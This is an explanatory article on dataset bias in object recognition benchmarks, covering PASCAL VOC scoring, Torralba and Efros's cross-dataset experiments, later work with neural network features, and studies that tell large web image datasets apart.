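# Dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks and why models learn context shortcuts

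## What is dataset bias in object recognition?

Object recognition is the branch of computer vision that names the objects in a photograph. Almost all of it relies on learning from examples. Researchers collect a dataset of photographs, people label what each one shows, and a program, called a model, adjusts its internal settings until its answers agree with the labels. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the images in such a dataset and the visual world it should represent, or between one dataset and another. It matters because a model can learn patterns specific to the dataset instead of what the objects look like.

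Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts images into classes, is trained to recognise boats. Nearly every boat in its training photographs floats on water, and few of the other photographs contain any water. The classifier can get the labels right by looking for hulls and masts or by looking for water, and the labels do not favour either method. Torralba and Efros (2011) used boats to make this point in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a real classifier that identified boats by the water at the bottom of the picture.

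### Tasks and scores

In *classification*, the model predicts whether an image contains an object of a given class. In *detection*, it also locates each such object by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. In *segmentation*, it assigns a class to every pixel, which separates a boat, for example, from the sea around it. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2010) defines all three tasks for a yearly competition that began in 2005 and whose format later competitions followed. Such competitions use a benchmark, which is a dataset with a fixed task, a test set and a score that researchers use to compare models.

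The simplest score is accuracy, the share of images the model gets right. Accuracy is nearly useless for a rare class. Boats appear in 172 of the 4,952 test images in the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, so a model that always answers "no boat" is right on 96.5% of them. The organisers therefore asked each team for a confidence value per image and scored the resulting ranking.

That score is average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall. Precision at a given point in the ranking is the share of images up to that point that contain the object. Recall is the share of all images with the object that appear by that point. If a model ranks five test images in the order boat, no boat, boat, no boat, no boat, precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2 at the first boat, and precision is 2/3 and recall is 1 at the second. AP is the average of the two precisions, (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. A perfect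 ranking would score 1.

The 2007 competition computed AP in a slightly different way, as the mean of the precision p at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall r, taking at each level the best precision that the model reaches at that recall or a higher one:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}}\ \max_{\tilde r\ge r}\,p(\tilde r)$$

For the five images, this comes to (6 × 1 + 5 × 2/3)/11, or about 0.85. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, explains that the organisers used every point of the ranking from 2010 because the eleven-point version was too crude to separate methods with low scores.

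Papers often report AP on a scale from 0 to 100. What counts as a good score depends on how common the object is. On the 2007 test set, a random ranking scores about 43 for people and about 4 for bottles, because people appear in about two-fifths of the photographs and bottles in very few. The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP. For example, a model with an AP of 83 on boats and 47 on chairs has an mAP of 65 over the two classes.

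Detection and segmentation also need a measure of location. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 pixels each share 50 pixels, they cover 150 in total, and their IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. PASCAL VOC counts a detection as correct only if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one fails even though half of each box lies inside the other. Segmentation uses the same ratio, applied to individual pixels. If a boat fills 100 pixels and the model marks all of them plus 100 pixels of the water around it, the IoU is 100/200, or 0.5. The 2007 competition used a more lenient measure for segmentation, the share of a class's true pixels that the model labels correctly. A model could get a perfect score for boats by labelling the whole image "boat", and the organisers switched to IoU the following year.

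### Why a high score does not show what the model has learned

A model can get every training image right by memorising it, so researchers test it on images it has never seen. In most benchmarks, the training and test images come from the same pool. The PASCAL VOC organisers collected the 2007 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, labelled 9,963 of them and split these into two nearly equal parts. Boats appear in 181 of the 5,011 images for training and validation (tuning a model before the final test) and in 172 of the 4,952 test images.

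Researchers do this because, if the two sets follow the same statistical distribution, a drop in score from training to test images is a sign of memorising and can't be blamed on harder or stranger test photographs. The competition built on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, departs slightly from this practice. Its organisers collected new test images but followed some of the procedures that had produced the training images, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

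Boats tend to appear with water in both the training and test halves of the pool. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, of which 98 show boats on water, 2 show boats on land, 20 show water without boats, and 880 show neither. One model answers "boat" whenever it detects water. It is right about the 98 boats on water and the 880 photographs with neither, so its accuracy is 97.8%. A second model relies on the boat itself, but misses 10 boats that are small or half hidden and mistakes other objects for boats in 12 photographs. It is right about 90 photographs with boats and 888 without, so its accuracy is also 97.8%.

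Suppose one model recognizes boats by the water around them and another by their shape. If the boats in a benchmark are all on water, the two models can have the same accuracy. But in photos of a boatyard, where the boats stand on trailers, the first model detects none of them.

The difference appears only in the 22 test photographs that show a boat without water or water without a boat, so it has little effect on average accuracy over all 1,000 images. Worst-group accuracy makes it visible. This metric is the model's lowest accuracy on any group when the images are divided by both class and context (boats on water, boats on land, empty water, everything else). The water model scores 0% because it gets every image of a boat on land or of empty water wrong.

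The water model's score also depends heavily on the 900 photographs without boats. These are the negative set, the images or regions that a dataset offers as examples of what the object is not. If 300 of them showed empty lakes and harbours, instead of 20, the score would drop to 69.8% and the problem would be obvious. A benchmark whose makers looked mostly for pictures of objects will have few photographs of empty water.

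Requiring models to locate objects as well as name them gives some protection against context shortcuts. Russakovsky and colleagues say that the ImageNet competition added object localization in 2011, with a bounding box for one object of each class the model names, to test whether algorithms learn the object's appearance "rather than its image context". A model that detects only water cannot draw a tight box around a boat, but a model that can locate objects could still use the water to decide whether a vague white shape is a boat or a shed.

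### Context, spurious cues and shortcuts

*Context* is everything in an image other than the object to be recognised. In a harbour scene, it includes the background and other objects, such as gulls and the people on deck. The *background* is what remains when one cuts out all the objects, such as grass, water or a room. Computer vision researchers also distinguish "things", which are objects that one can count, like chairs, from "stuff", which is material without clear boundaries, like sky or grass (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014, *Microsoft COCO*). Backgrounds are mostly stuff.

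A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so under conditions in which the model will be used. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the use. Water is a spurious cue for boats if the classifier will be used in a boatyard, or on a harbour camera that shows water in every frame whether a boat is there or not. It may work perfectly well for someone who only wants to find boat pictures in a holiday album. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues similarly distinguish object recognition from image retrieval, and say that "unintentional" regularities in a dataset limit what a score can show about recognition.

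A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and scores well on the benchmark but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by how well they generalise. In a boat classifier, for example, the rule "any white pixel means a boat" would fail even on the training images. A rule that memorises the training images would pass on those but fail on the test set. The rule "water means a boat" would pass on both but fail on photos of boats in a boatyard. The intended rule, which uses the boat's shape, would work on all of these images. Geirhos and colleagues argue that when the test images follow the same distribution as the training images, the last two rules can't be told apart, and that distinguishing them requires systematically different images.

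A *distribution shift* is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested or used on. The boatyard is one example, and a change of camera or season is another. A shift does not harm a model if the features it relies on still predict the correct label.

A dataset can be biased without giving a classifier a spurious cue. The PASCAL VOC organisers downloaded their 2007 photographs in January, when Flickr listed the most recent pictures first. This biased the dataset, which has more Christmas trees than a year-round sample would. The bias does not help a classifier recognise boats, because Christmas trees do not predict boats. The trees would become a spurious cue for sofas if the two appeared together more often in the dataset than in the living rooms where someone later uses the model.

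### Bias compared with what?

In many branches of machine learning the dataset is the problem to be solved, but in computer vision, as Torralba and Efros put it, datasets "are supposed to be a representation of the world". How well a dataset does this depends on whose view of the world it should represent and for what purpose, since a wandering bird sees a different world from a wandering person. Object recognition datasets are usually assumed to represent the surroundings that people typically encounter and the objects they commonly find there.

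Nobody can measure a dataset's bias directly, because that would require comparing it with the visual world, which could only be represented by another dataset with its own biases. Researchers therefore compare datasets with each other. One method is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another that shows the same kinds of object. How well the model does is its *cross-dataset generalization*. Another method is *dataset classification*, also called Name That Dataset, in which a model tries to identify which dataset an image comes from. If several datasets were fair samples of the same world, a model should lose little performance when moved between them and should do no better than chance at telling them apart. Passing both tests does not show that datasets are unbiased, however, because two datasets with the same bias would also pass.

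Dataset bias here means coverage bias, which concerns how well a dataset represents the range of things and scenes in the world. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) distinguishes this from social bias, another common meaning of "bias" in this field. Social bias concerns how a dataset shows people, for instance by gender or race, and it raises questions of fairness that can arise within a single dataset. The paper gives the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but is an extremely poor sample of the world. The two kinds of bias overlap, since a collection with few photographs from some countries has both.

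### The datasets that recur

Five of the frequently discussed datasets have object labels, and three are very large collections of web images.

| Dataset | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 101 categories of object, usually one object per picture and little clutter |
| PASCAL VOC | Flickr photographs labelled for 20 everyday classes, with boxes and, for some, pixel outlines |
| ImageNet | Over 14 million images sorted under 21,841 concepts; its best-known benchmark uses 1,000 classes |
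| COCO | 328,000 everyday scenes with 91 types of object and 2.5 million individually outlined objects |
| ADE20k | Indoor and outdoor scenes with labels for both things and stuff, pixel by pixel |
| YFCC | 100 million images from Flickr |
| CC | 12 million pairs of image and text from the Internet |
| DataComp | 1 billion pairs of image and text from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk |

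Researchers can also use datasets with pixel labels to train models that separate objects from their backgrounds in other photographs, where no one has outlined the objects by hand. For example, *HullProbe* (2026), a study of ship classifiers, uses a segmentation model trained on ADE20k to outline its ships.

YFCC, CC and DataComp are not benchmarks in the sense above. Liu and He point out that many such collections have no split between training and validation images, because their creators intended them for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, and not for any single task. Image-text pairs are also used to train vision-language models, which can label an image or answer questions about it.

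## What did Torralba and Efros measure in 2011?

In 2011, Torralba and Efros compared the datasets that researchers had been using for years to compare algorithms. They trained a classifier to identify which of twelve popular datasets an image came from, trained car and person classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, tested detectors on negative examples from other datasets, and calculated how useful a training image from one dataset is for another dataset's benchmark.

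Ponce, Berg and colleagues had raised similar doubts in 2006. Their chapter, *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, showed the pixel-by-pixel average of all the pictures in each Caltech-101 class. Many of the averages showed a recognisable object, because the photographs put it in the centre, at the same size and in the same pose. Objects in varied positions and poses would have averaged out to an even blur. The best accuracy on Caltech-101 had risen from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006, but the three leading methods modelled objects in completely different ways, so the chapter leaves open whether the rise meant better models of objects.

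The chapter also describes an early test on unfamiliar images. The first PASCAL competition, in 2005, had two test sets, one from the same sources as the training images and one that the organisers assembled from new sources, such as Google image search and local photographs. Entrants did worse on the new images. But the organisers had also meant these to be harder, with more clutter and more half-hidden objects, so nobody could tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity. Some of the 2011 results have the same problem.

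### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros began with a game in which they showed people three images from each of twelve datasets and asked them to match the images to the datasets. The datasets ranged from COIL-100 (household objects on a black background) and Corel (professional stock photographs) to PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. Most people in their laboratories got more than 75% right, and Torralba and Efros report on their project page that the winner at the 2011 conference got all twelve.

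They then trained a classifier on 1,000 random images from each dataset and tested it on 300 others from each, repeating the test 20 times. The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM takes an image as a list of numbers *x*, such as the brightness of each pixel in a thumbnail or counts of small edge patterns. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to a constant, which gives the score *w·x + b*. A positive score means "yes". For a question such as "is this image from Corel?", training chooses the weights that minimise

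$$\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)$$

where *y* is +1 for Corel images and −1 for all others. The sum adds a penalty for every training image that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The other term keeps the weights small, which leaves a wide gap between the two groups, and *C* sets the balance. Torralba and Efros trained twelve such classifiers, one per dataset, according to their talk slides in the University of Washington's *CSE 590V* (2011) seminar. The highest score decides which dataset an image belongs to.

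The best version of the SVM matched 39% of the images to the right dataset, compared with about 8% (1/12) by chance. Accuracy was still rising as Torralba and Efros added training images. The 39% can't be compared with the 75% that people reached, because people saw three images from each dataset, chosen as the easiest for the SVM to classify, while the SVM had to classify random images one at a time.

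The classifier often confused datasets of whole scenes with each other, and datasets of single objects with each other, especially Caltech-101 and its successor Caltech-256. Part of its 39% accuracy therefore reflects the datasets' different purposes. Someone collecting street scenes and someone collecting single objects will end up with different pictures even if both do their work well.

To control for this, Torralba and Efros used bounding boxes to crop the cars from five datasets and repeated the test on the crops. The SVM classifier still identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The most recognisable Caltech-101 cars were in side view, those from ImageNet were often racing cars, and PASCAL VOC had cars from unusual angles. LabelMe cars resembled those in SUN09 but were often partly hidden by small objects. The experiment doesn't establish that the classifier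 relied on these differences, and sharpness or colour could also have helped it.

*Contemplating Visual Emotions* (2018) later applied the game to photographs labelled by emotion, and Liu and He applied it to web-scale datasets.

### Moving a classifier to another dataset

Name That Dataset shows that datasets differ, but the difference may not harm recognition, as with the January Christmas trees in PASCAL VOC. Torralba and Efros therefore measured cross-dataset generalization on six datasets that all have boxes around cars and people. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet and Caltech-101; SUN09 and LabelMe, which show whole scenes with many labelled objects; and MSRC, a small collection from Microsoft Research in Cambridge.

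For the classification task, they described each image by counts of small local patterns, ignoring their positions, and used a nonlinear SVM. They trained each classifier on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without. Each test used 50 images with the object and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would have an AP of about 5 out of 100. The scores for cars were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean of the other five |
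|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 | 26.8 |

Each row shows one classifier's scores across the test sets. The Caltech-101 classifier ranks its own dataset's test images almost perfectly, scoring 96.9. It scores at most 42.1 on the other datasets, and its 7.5 on SUN09 is barely better than a random ranking. Each column compares classifiers trained on different datasets on the same test images. In the SUN09 column, the classifier trained on SUN09 scores 28.2, and the other five score between 7.5 and 14.7.

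Averaged over the six datasets, the car classifiers score 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the others, a drop of 48%. Torralba and Efros remark that a drop this large would move the winner of a PASCAL competition to near the bottom. For person classifiers, the average falls from 43.7 to 23.4.

Torralba and Efros summarise each row by its "percent drop", which is the home score minus the mean score elsewhere, divided by the home score. This number reflects both bias and the difficulty of the test sets, because the two scores come from different images. For example, the person classifier trained on ImageNet scores 20.7 at home and 33.9 on average elsewhere, a "drop" of −63%. The high average comes entirely from Caltech-101 (76.7) and MSRC (61.0), where people are easy to find. On the other three datasets, the classifier averages about 10.6. On each of the five datasets other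 than ImageNet, it does worse than the classifier trained on that dataset.

The averages over all six datasets don't have this problem. Each test set has the same weight in the same-dataset average (53.4) as in the cross-dataset average (27.5), so a hard test set lowers both. The very high same-dataset scores on Caltech-101 and MSRC could still skew the averages. Without these two datasets, the averages are 38.7 and 22.6, a loss of 42%, so most of the effect remains.

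For detection, Torralba and Efros used a standard detector of the time, a linear SVM applied to edge directions inside each box. Its AP for people averaged 71.1 when it was tested on the dataset it was trained on and 45.6 on the other datasets, a drop of 36%. For cars, they report an average drop of 48%, but the means they give, 72.4 and 44.8, imply 38%. If Caltech-101 and MSRC are excluded, the drop for cars among the remaining four datasets is 27%.

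Context may explain the smaller loss in detection, since a detector's input is one box at a time, with little of the surroundings, while a classifier's input is the whole picture. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two tasks also differ in their features, training images and test sets. The samples were also small, with 100 cars or people for training each detector and ten in each test run. Averaging over 20 runs reduces the resulting noise, but two classes provide little evidence about whole datasets.

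### Changing only the negatives

Testing a car detector on another dataset changes both the cars and the pictures without cars, called negatives. To find out how much the negatives matter, Torralba and Efros tested each detector on cars from its own dataset but replaced the negatives with a mixture from all six datasets. They kept the number of negatives the same, so that chance performance would not change.

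| Dataset | Cars, own negatives | Cars, mixed negatives | People, own negatives | People, mixed negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

Detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL lose between 15 and 22% of their average precision, evidently because they give high scores to some things in other datasets that aren't cars or people. Detectors trained on ImageNet lose nothing, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of ImageNet's own negatives. They suspect that Caltech-101 and MSRC show no drop because their objects are too easy to find.

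This experiment is cleaner than the cross-dataset test because the positive examples stay the same and only the negative ones change. The negatives still come from six datasets, which together may leave out much of what a detector would encounter in use.

Torralba and Efros then ask whether a negative set is large enough for a classifier to learn which features matter, and they use boats as an example. If every training image with water also shows a boat, a positive weight on water in the SVM formula raises the scores of the boats without adding a penalty for any other image. If a photograph of an empty lake is added, with *y* = −1, the weight on water raises its score too, and the penalty grows. With enough empty lakes, rivers and harbours, training reaches a lower penalty by putting the weight on hulls and masts. The problem is worse for classification than for detection, where a box of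 empty sea beside a boat already counts as a negative.

Torralba and Efros did not test this argument, because it would have required an enormous number of labelled negatives. Their experiment shows that unfamiliar negatives can cause false detections, but not how many training images of empty lakes it would take to stop a classifier from relying on water.

An earlier study had shown more directly that classifiers could use the background as a cue. J. Zhang and others, as summarised by Ponce and colleagues, separated the features inside each object's outline from those outside it in the 2005 PASCAL images. A classifier trained and tested on the background alone could often name the object when the test images came from familiar sources. It did less well on images from new sources, and for bicycles it was close to guessing.

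The study also shuffled backgrounds between pictures, so that a face might appear with the background of a car. A classifier trained on the original pictures did much worse on the shuffled ones, while one trained on shuffled pictures did about as well on the originals as the one trained on them. Shuffling can also change the amount of clutter in a picture, so the missing background cue may not explain all of the drop in performance. But adding the original background to the object's own features did not improve results over the object's features alone, so relying on the background exposed this type of classifier to errors in new settings without making it more accurate in familiar ones.

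### What a foreign training image is worth

If a team needs more cars to train a PASCAL classifier, it could take them from LabelMe. Torralba and Efros wanted to know how many LabelMe cars it takes to replace one PASCAL car. Write $AP_i^j(n)$ for the AP of a detector trained on *n* samples from dataset *i* and tested on dataset *j*. The sample value α of dataset *i* on benchmark *j* is the number for which

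$$AP_j^j(n)=AP_i^j(n/\alpha)$$

If a sample from another dataset has a value of α on a benchmark, *n* samples from the benchmark's own dataset are as useful for training as *n*/α samples from the other one. A LabelMe car has a value of 0.26 on the PASCAL benchmark, so replacing one PASCAL car takes 1/0.26, or nearly four, LabelMe cars.

PASCAL VOC 2007 has 1,250 car samples. Torralba and Efros estimate that a modest improvement, perhaps 10 points of AP, would take ten times as many. That means 12,500 cars from PASCAL or about 48,000 (12,500/0.26) from LabelMe, which they round to 50,000.

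The calculation assumes that α stays the same as the datasets grow. In their experiments, the logarithm of 1 − AP falls in a straight line as the logarithm of *n* rises, so that $1-AP_i^j(n)=c_i\,n^{-k}$ for some constants $c_i$ and *k*. If the home and foreign lines have the same slope *k*, putting this into the definition gives

$$\alpha=\left(\frac{c_j}{c_i}\right)^{1/k}$$

and *n* drops out. If the slopes differ, α changes with *n*. Torralba and Efros estimated it by shifting one curve sideways until it matched the other, which works best when the curves are parallel. The figure of 50,000 is therefore an extrapolation, and a rough one.

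The values aren't symmetrical. A SUN09 car is worth 0.91 LabelMe cars on the LabelMe benchmark, but a LabelMe car is worth only 0.41 SUN09 cars on SUN09. Similarly, a PASCAL car is worth 0.88 ImageNet cars on ImageNet, but an ImageNet car is worth only 0.40 PASCAL cars on PASCAL. On Caltech-101, cars from the other datasets have a value of zero.

Every sample from another dataset is worth less than one of the benchmark's own training samples. The value could exceed 1, since a dataset with more varied cars could be better for training than the benchmark's own training set. Torralba and Efros attribute the low values to the datasets' biases. They also judge the value of existing datasets for real-world use as "better than nothing, but not by much". This judgment is less secure because they only measured how useful the datasets are for each other's benchmarks.

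### Four sources of bias, and advice on three

At least some of the pictures in each of the six datasets come from the Internet or everyday photography, so the size of these losses needs explaining. Torralba and Efros suggest four causes.

*Selection bias* comes from preferring certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. In their talk, Torralba and Efros illustrated it with Flickr photos of Paris, which show what people find memorable on holiday and look little like the city in Google Street View. They advise collecting images from several search engines in several countries or, better, starting with a large pool of unlabelled images and paying many people to label them. Automatically gathered datasets did better in Name That Dataset than hand-picked ones.

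*Capture bias* comes from how people take photographs. They center the object, for instance, and a Google search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. Dataset makers can reduce this bias by mirroring images, shifting or distorting them slightly, and cropping them automatically, although mirroring also reverses any text.

The way images are photographed can leave traces that people cannot see. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, cut a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the centre of each image, too small for a person to recognise anything. In COIL-100, a set of objects photographed under controlled conditions, a classifier identified the right object from the patch 71% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. In PASCAL, its accuracy was 7.6%, compared with 5.3% by chance.

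A patch from the centre may contain a bit of fur or metal, which would be a legitimate clue to the object. To check, Model and Shamir trained classifiers to tell patches of cars from patches of animals in four datasets. The classifiers were right 63 to 73% of the time within a dataset, but only 48 to 52% of the time on the other datasets, which is about chance. Any clues to the object in the patches therefore seem to work only within one dataset.

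*Label bias* arises because categories have vague boundaries and people draw them differently. One labeller may write "grass" where another writes "lawn", and a "painting" in one dataset may be a "picture" in another. Torralba and Efros offer advice on each of the other sources of bias but none on this one.

*Negative set bias* is the one bias that Torralba and Efros measured directly. To reduce it, they propose adding negatives from other datasets. They also report a suggestion from Mark Everingham, an organiser of the PASCAL competition, to run standard algorithms over a very large unlabelled collection, keep the images in which the algorithms detect the object, and have people remove any that do contain it. But the resulting dataset will be unfairly hard for the algorithms used to select it.

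The experiments don't show how much each of the four sources of bias contributes to the drop in performance across datasets. Only negative set bias has its own experiment. The test on cropped cars removes most of the scene but doesn't separate selection bias from capture bias. Torralba and Efros recommend running all these tests on a new dataset before others have spent years working with it.

### Better features, same problem?

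Torralba and Efros argue that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. They are responding to the possibility that the datasets were good enough and the algorithms were at fault, since a child learns to see in a few rooms and streets and still copes elsewhere, and a better algorithm might do the same.

In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and researchers began to use the values inside such networks as ready-made descriptions of images. Some early results suggested that these descriptions had largely solved the problem of moving between datasets. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* by repeating the 2011 tests with both the network descriptions and the older ones, which counted local patterns. They used twelve datasets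 whose classes Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo (2014) had matched up in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*.

The network features made Name That Dataset easier, even when the test was limited to 40 classes that four of the datasets share, with equal numbers of images from each class. Differences in subject matter therefore can't explain the result. Features that describe an image in more detail also capture more of the traits specific to its dataset.

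How well a classifier worked on another dataset depended on the object class. Tommasi and colleagues trained a classifier on the toy cars of ETH80, a laboratory dataset, and tested it on the real cars of MSRCORID, a collection from Microsoft Research. Its average precision was 25.2 with the old features and 90.9 with the network features, nearly as good as the 99.7 achieved by a classifier trained on MSRCORID. The ETH80 cow classifier scored 90.1 on ETH80 itself, but on MSRCORID it scored only 2.0 with the old features and 5.3 with the network features, when a random ranking would score about 2.

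Tommasi and colleagues think the network's own training may be responsible, because its 1,000 classes included cars but not cows. They did not test this by training a network without cars. If they are right, the result for cars came from the many more cars the network had already seen in data from outside the experiment, and the features had not removed dataset bias for cars.

The choice of negative images still mattered. The cow classifier trained on MSRCORID scored 97.7 on that dataset and averaged 21.3 on the other three. When Tommasi and colleagues tested it on the other datasets' cows but kept the negatives from MSRCORID, the average rose to 57.3, so nearly half of the drop had come from images without cows. The same change helped the ETH80 classifier much less, so its toy cows were themselves poor examples for learning to recognize real ones.

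Labeling problems also affect the car results. The PASCAL classifier with network features scored only 14.5 on PASCAL and did better on the two object datasets. A PASCAL picture chosen as an example of "people" may also show a car, but it counts as a negative for cars in both training and testing. Because the score on PASCAL is so low, the percent drop comes out at −59%, which makes it useless.

Tommasi and colleagues had a more general complaint about percent drop. Losing 75% of a perfect score is not the same as losing 75% of a score of 25. They proposed a measure based on the difference between the home score and the mean elsewhere:

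$$CD=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{Self}-\text{Mean others})/100}}$$

A CD of 0.5 means no difference between the home and away scores, and a higher value means more bias. For the MSRCORID car classifier, the home score is 99.7 and the mean away score is 50.8, which gives a CD of 0.62. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but the difference in scores must be between −100 and 100, which limits CD to between about 0.27 and 0.73. Because the home and away scores come from different test images, CD has the same weakness as percent drop when one test set is harder than another.

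Better features can reduce bias by one of the two measures and increase it by the other. In a test with 40 classes, Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers on Caltech-256 and tested them on that dataset, on ImageNet and on SUN, a scene dataset. With the old features, accuracy was 25.2% on Caltech-256 and averaged 12.2% on the other two. With the network features, it was 73.2% on Caltech-256 and averaged about 38% on the other two. The percent drop fell from 51.5 to 47.9, suggesting less bias, but CD rose from 0.53 to 0.58, suggesting more. For anyone who wants to use the classifier, the threefold gain in accuracy on the other datasets matters more than either measure. Some of that gain may be due to the network having learned its features from ImageNet, one of those datasets.

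In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) proposed a training method that separates what datasets share from what is peculiar to each. But when Tommasi and colleagues used stronger features from neural networks, they mostly got better results by pooling all the images than by using this method.

They had more success with self-labelling. They trained a classifier on images from the Bing search engine, used it to label images from Caltech-256 or SUN, and added the two most confident examples per class to the training set with their predicted labels. After ten rounds, accuracy on the new dataset had improved, especially when there were few Bing images to start with. The method needs images from the new dataset, though not their labels, so it can only help someone who already knows where the classifier will be used.

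## Can today's large image datasets still be told apart, and by what?

Neural networks can now tell large web datasets apart far more reliably than the 2011 classifier could tell apart the datasets of its day. Researchers disagree about how the networks do this. One explanation is that the datasets differ in content, with more street scenes in some and more product photographs in others. The other is that their pictures originally had different pixel dimensions, so resizing them to fit a network leaves different traces, which people can't see. If content is responsible, dataset makers can respond by collecting more varied pictures, but that wouldn't remove the traces of resizing.

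### Name That Dataset with a million images each

Liu and He picked six datasets meant to be broad: YFCC, CC, DataComp, ImageNet, WIT (11.5 million image-text pairs from Wikipedia) and LAION (2 billion pairs from Common Crawl). In their main experiment, they trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network with 27 million parameters, to classify images by dataset, using a million images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp. They then tested it on 10,000 new images from each, one at a time, and it classified 84.7% correctly, against 33.3% by chance.

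They repeated the experiment for all 20 ways of choosing three datasets out of the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and only the four combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION fell below 80%. Both datasets consist of Common Crawl images that CLIP, a vision-language model, scored as a good match for their captions. Datasets built in similar ways are evidently harder to tell apart. With all six datasets at once, accuracy was 69.2%, against 16.7% by chance.

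A network can tell a dataset even from a deliberate replica. ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, collected in an attempt to follow the original procedure exactly. Liu and He trained a network on 8,000 images from each test set, and it correctly identified which set new images came from 81.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The task doesn't need a large network either. A version of ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp. Twenty machine-learning researchers did much worse, averaging 45.4% when they each sorted 100 images from these three datasets with no time limit and free access to labelled examples. The 14 who had worked in computer vision did no better than the rest. Some noticed DataComp's white backgrounds or YFCC's scenery, but many of the patterns they mentioned, such as the presence of people, occur in all three datasets.

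### Memorisation and simple file traces

Liu and He tested what memorising the training images would look like by randomly splitting YFCC images into three false "datasets" with no real differences between them. The network could learn the labels of 10,000 training images per set, but not of 100,000, and it scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level. On the real datasets, accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per dataset to 84.7% with a million, so the network must have found patterns that run through each dataset.

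These patterns could still be trivial. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, discards some detail to save space, so two datasets saved at different JPEG settings would differ in a way unrelated to what the pictures show. Liu and He therefore altered all the training and test images in ways that should disrupt such traces, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong random colour changes, 75.1% with heavy noise, and 78.1% with heavy blur. It was 78.4% when the images were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and 68.4% at 32 by 32. They concluded that low-level traces are not the main explanation, but the tests are evidence only against traces that these changes destroy.

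Liu and He also tested whether a network trained to name the dataset an image came from learns anything about objects. They froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on its output to name ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classifier got 27.7% right, compared with 6.7% for a network with random parameters and 68.0% for one that had learned by filling in missing parts of images. So the network had learned some features that help identify objects, but it could still have relied mostly on other features to name the dataset. Liu and He say the form of the bias remains largely unclear.

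### Removing most of the image

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to identify the differences by removing most of the information from each image. They used existing models to turn images from YFCC, CC and DataComp into outlines, captions and other reduced forms, then trained a new classifier on each form. Most were ConvNeXt-Tiny networks, trained on a million images per dataset as before but for less time, which lowered the accuracy on unaltered images to 82.0%.

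| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0 |
| Only fine detail, such as texture and sharp edges | 79.2 |
| The image after an autoencoder had compressed and rebuilt it | 77.4 |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2 |
| A map of how far away each point is | 73.1 |
| Only coarse, smooth variation | 70.4 |
| A segmentation map with 150 classes | 69.8 |
| A caption of one paragraph | 66.1 |
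| A caption of one sentence | 63.8 |
| Bounding boxes with the names of the objects | 61.9 |
| A new image generated from the one-sentence caption | 58.1 |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| A list of the objects present | about 52 |
| The average colour of the image | 48.5 |
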